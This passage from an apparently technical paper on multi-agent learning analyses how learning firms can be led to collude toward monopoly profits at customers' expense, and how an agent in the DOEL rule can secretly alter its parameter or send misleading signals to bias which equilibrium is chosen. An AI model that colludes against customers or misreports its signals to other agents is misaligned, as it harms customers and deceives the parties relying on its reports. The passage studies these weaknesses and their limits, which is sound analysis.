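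Wang and Wu apply their theorem to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. If the firms are patient, remember enough and observe one another accurately, suitable learning settings always lead them to collude, and identical firms can come arbitrarily close to monopoly profits. This result is good for every firm, but the game does not count customers' welfare. Wang and Wu give no bound on how long learning takes, and it is unlikely to be fast in every game because finding an approximate stationary equilibrium that holds from every state is PPAD-hard.

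### Would agents signal honestly?

Each agent in DOEL computes its bit from its own private returns. Kiremitci and colleagues show that if agents use different values of $\xi$, they learn the equilibrium that maximises a different welfare function, one that gives more weight to agents with smaller $\xi$. Shah and Marden found the same kind of weakness in the rule of Marden, Young and Pao.

Chicken shows how strong the effect can be. In the version from the section on recommendations, the two pure equilibria have payoffs (7, 2) and (2, 7). If both agents use $\xi = 0.1$ and $C^i = 7$, they endorse each equilibrium on average once in 100,000 trials. If agent 1 secretly uses $\xi = 0.01$ instead, it still always sends 1 at its favourite equilibrium, so the endorsement rate there is unchanged. At the other equilibrium it sends 1 with probability $0.01^5 = 10^{-10}$, which makes its favourite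 100,000 times as common among endorsed outcomes. If agent 2 does the same, the two equilibria are equally common again, but each is endorsed 100,000 times less often than when both agents used 0.1. Competition for influence can therefore stop the agents from agreeing on anything.

The simplest lie is to send 0 at every outcome except one's favourite. The other agents would find this hard to detect, since honest agents also send 0 at random and nobody knows how often a particular agent should. Shah and Marden suggest that communication, and rules that don't rely on interdependence, may make learning more robust to deviant agents. DOEL has both features, but a dishonest agent can manipulate the result through the bits it sends.

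The equilibrium test limits the harm a dishonest agent can do. If the other agents apply the test honestly and their estimates are accurate, they endorse only joint policies from which none of them could gain more than its tolerance by deviating. The dishonest agent can choose among these policies but cannot impose any other. In the prisoner's dilemma with no tolerance, for example, lying cannot make an honest agent cooperate while its partner defects. The test protects agents with high tolerance much less, and DOEL relies on these agents when no exact equilibrium has high welfare.
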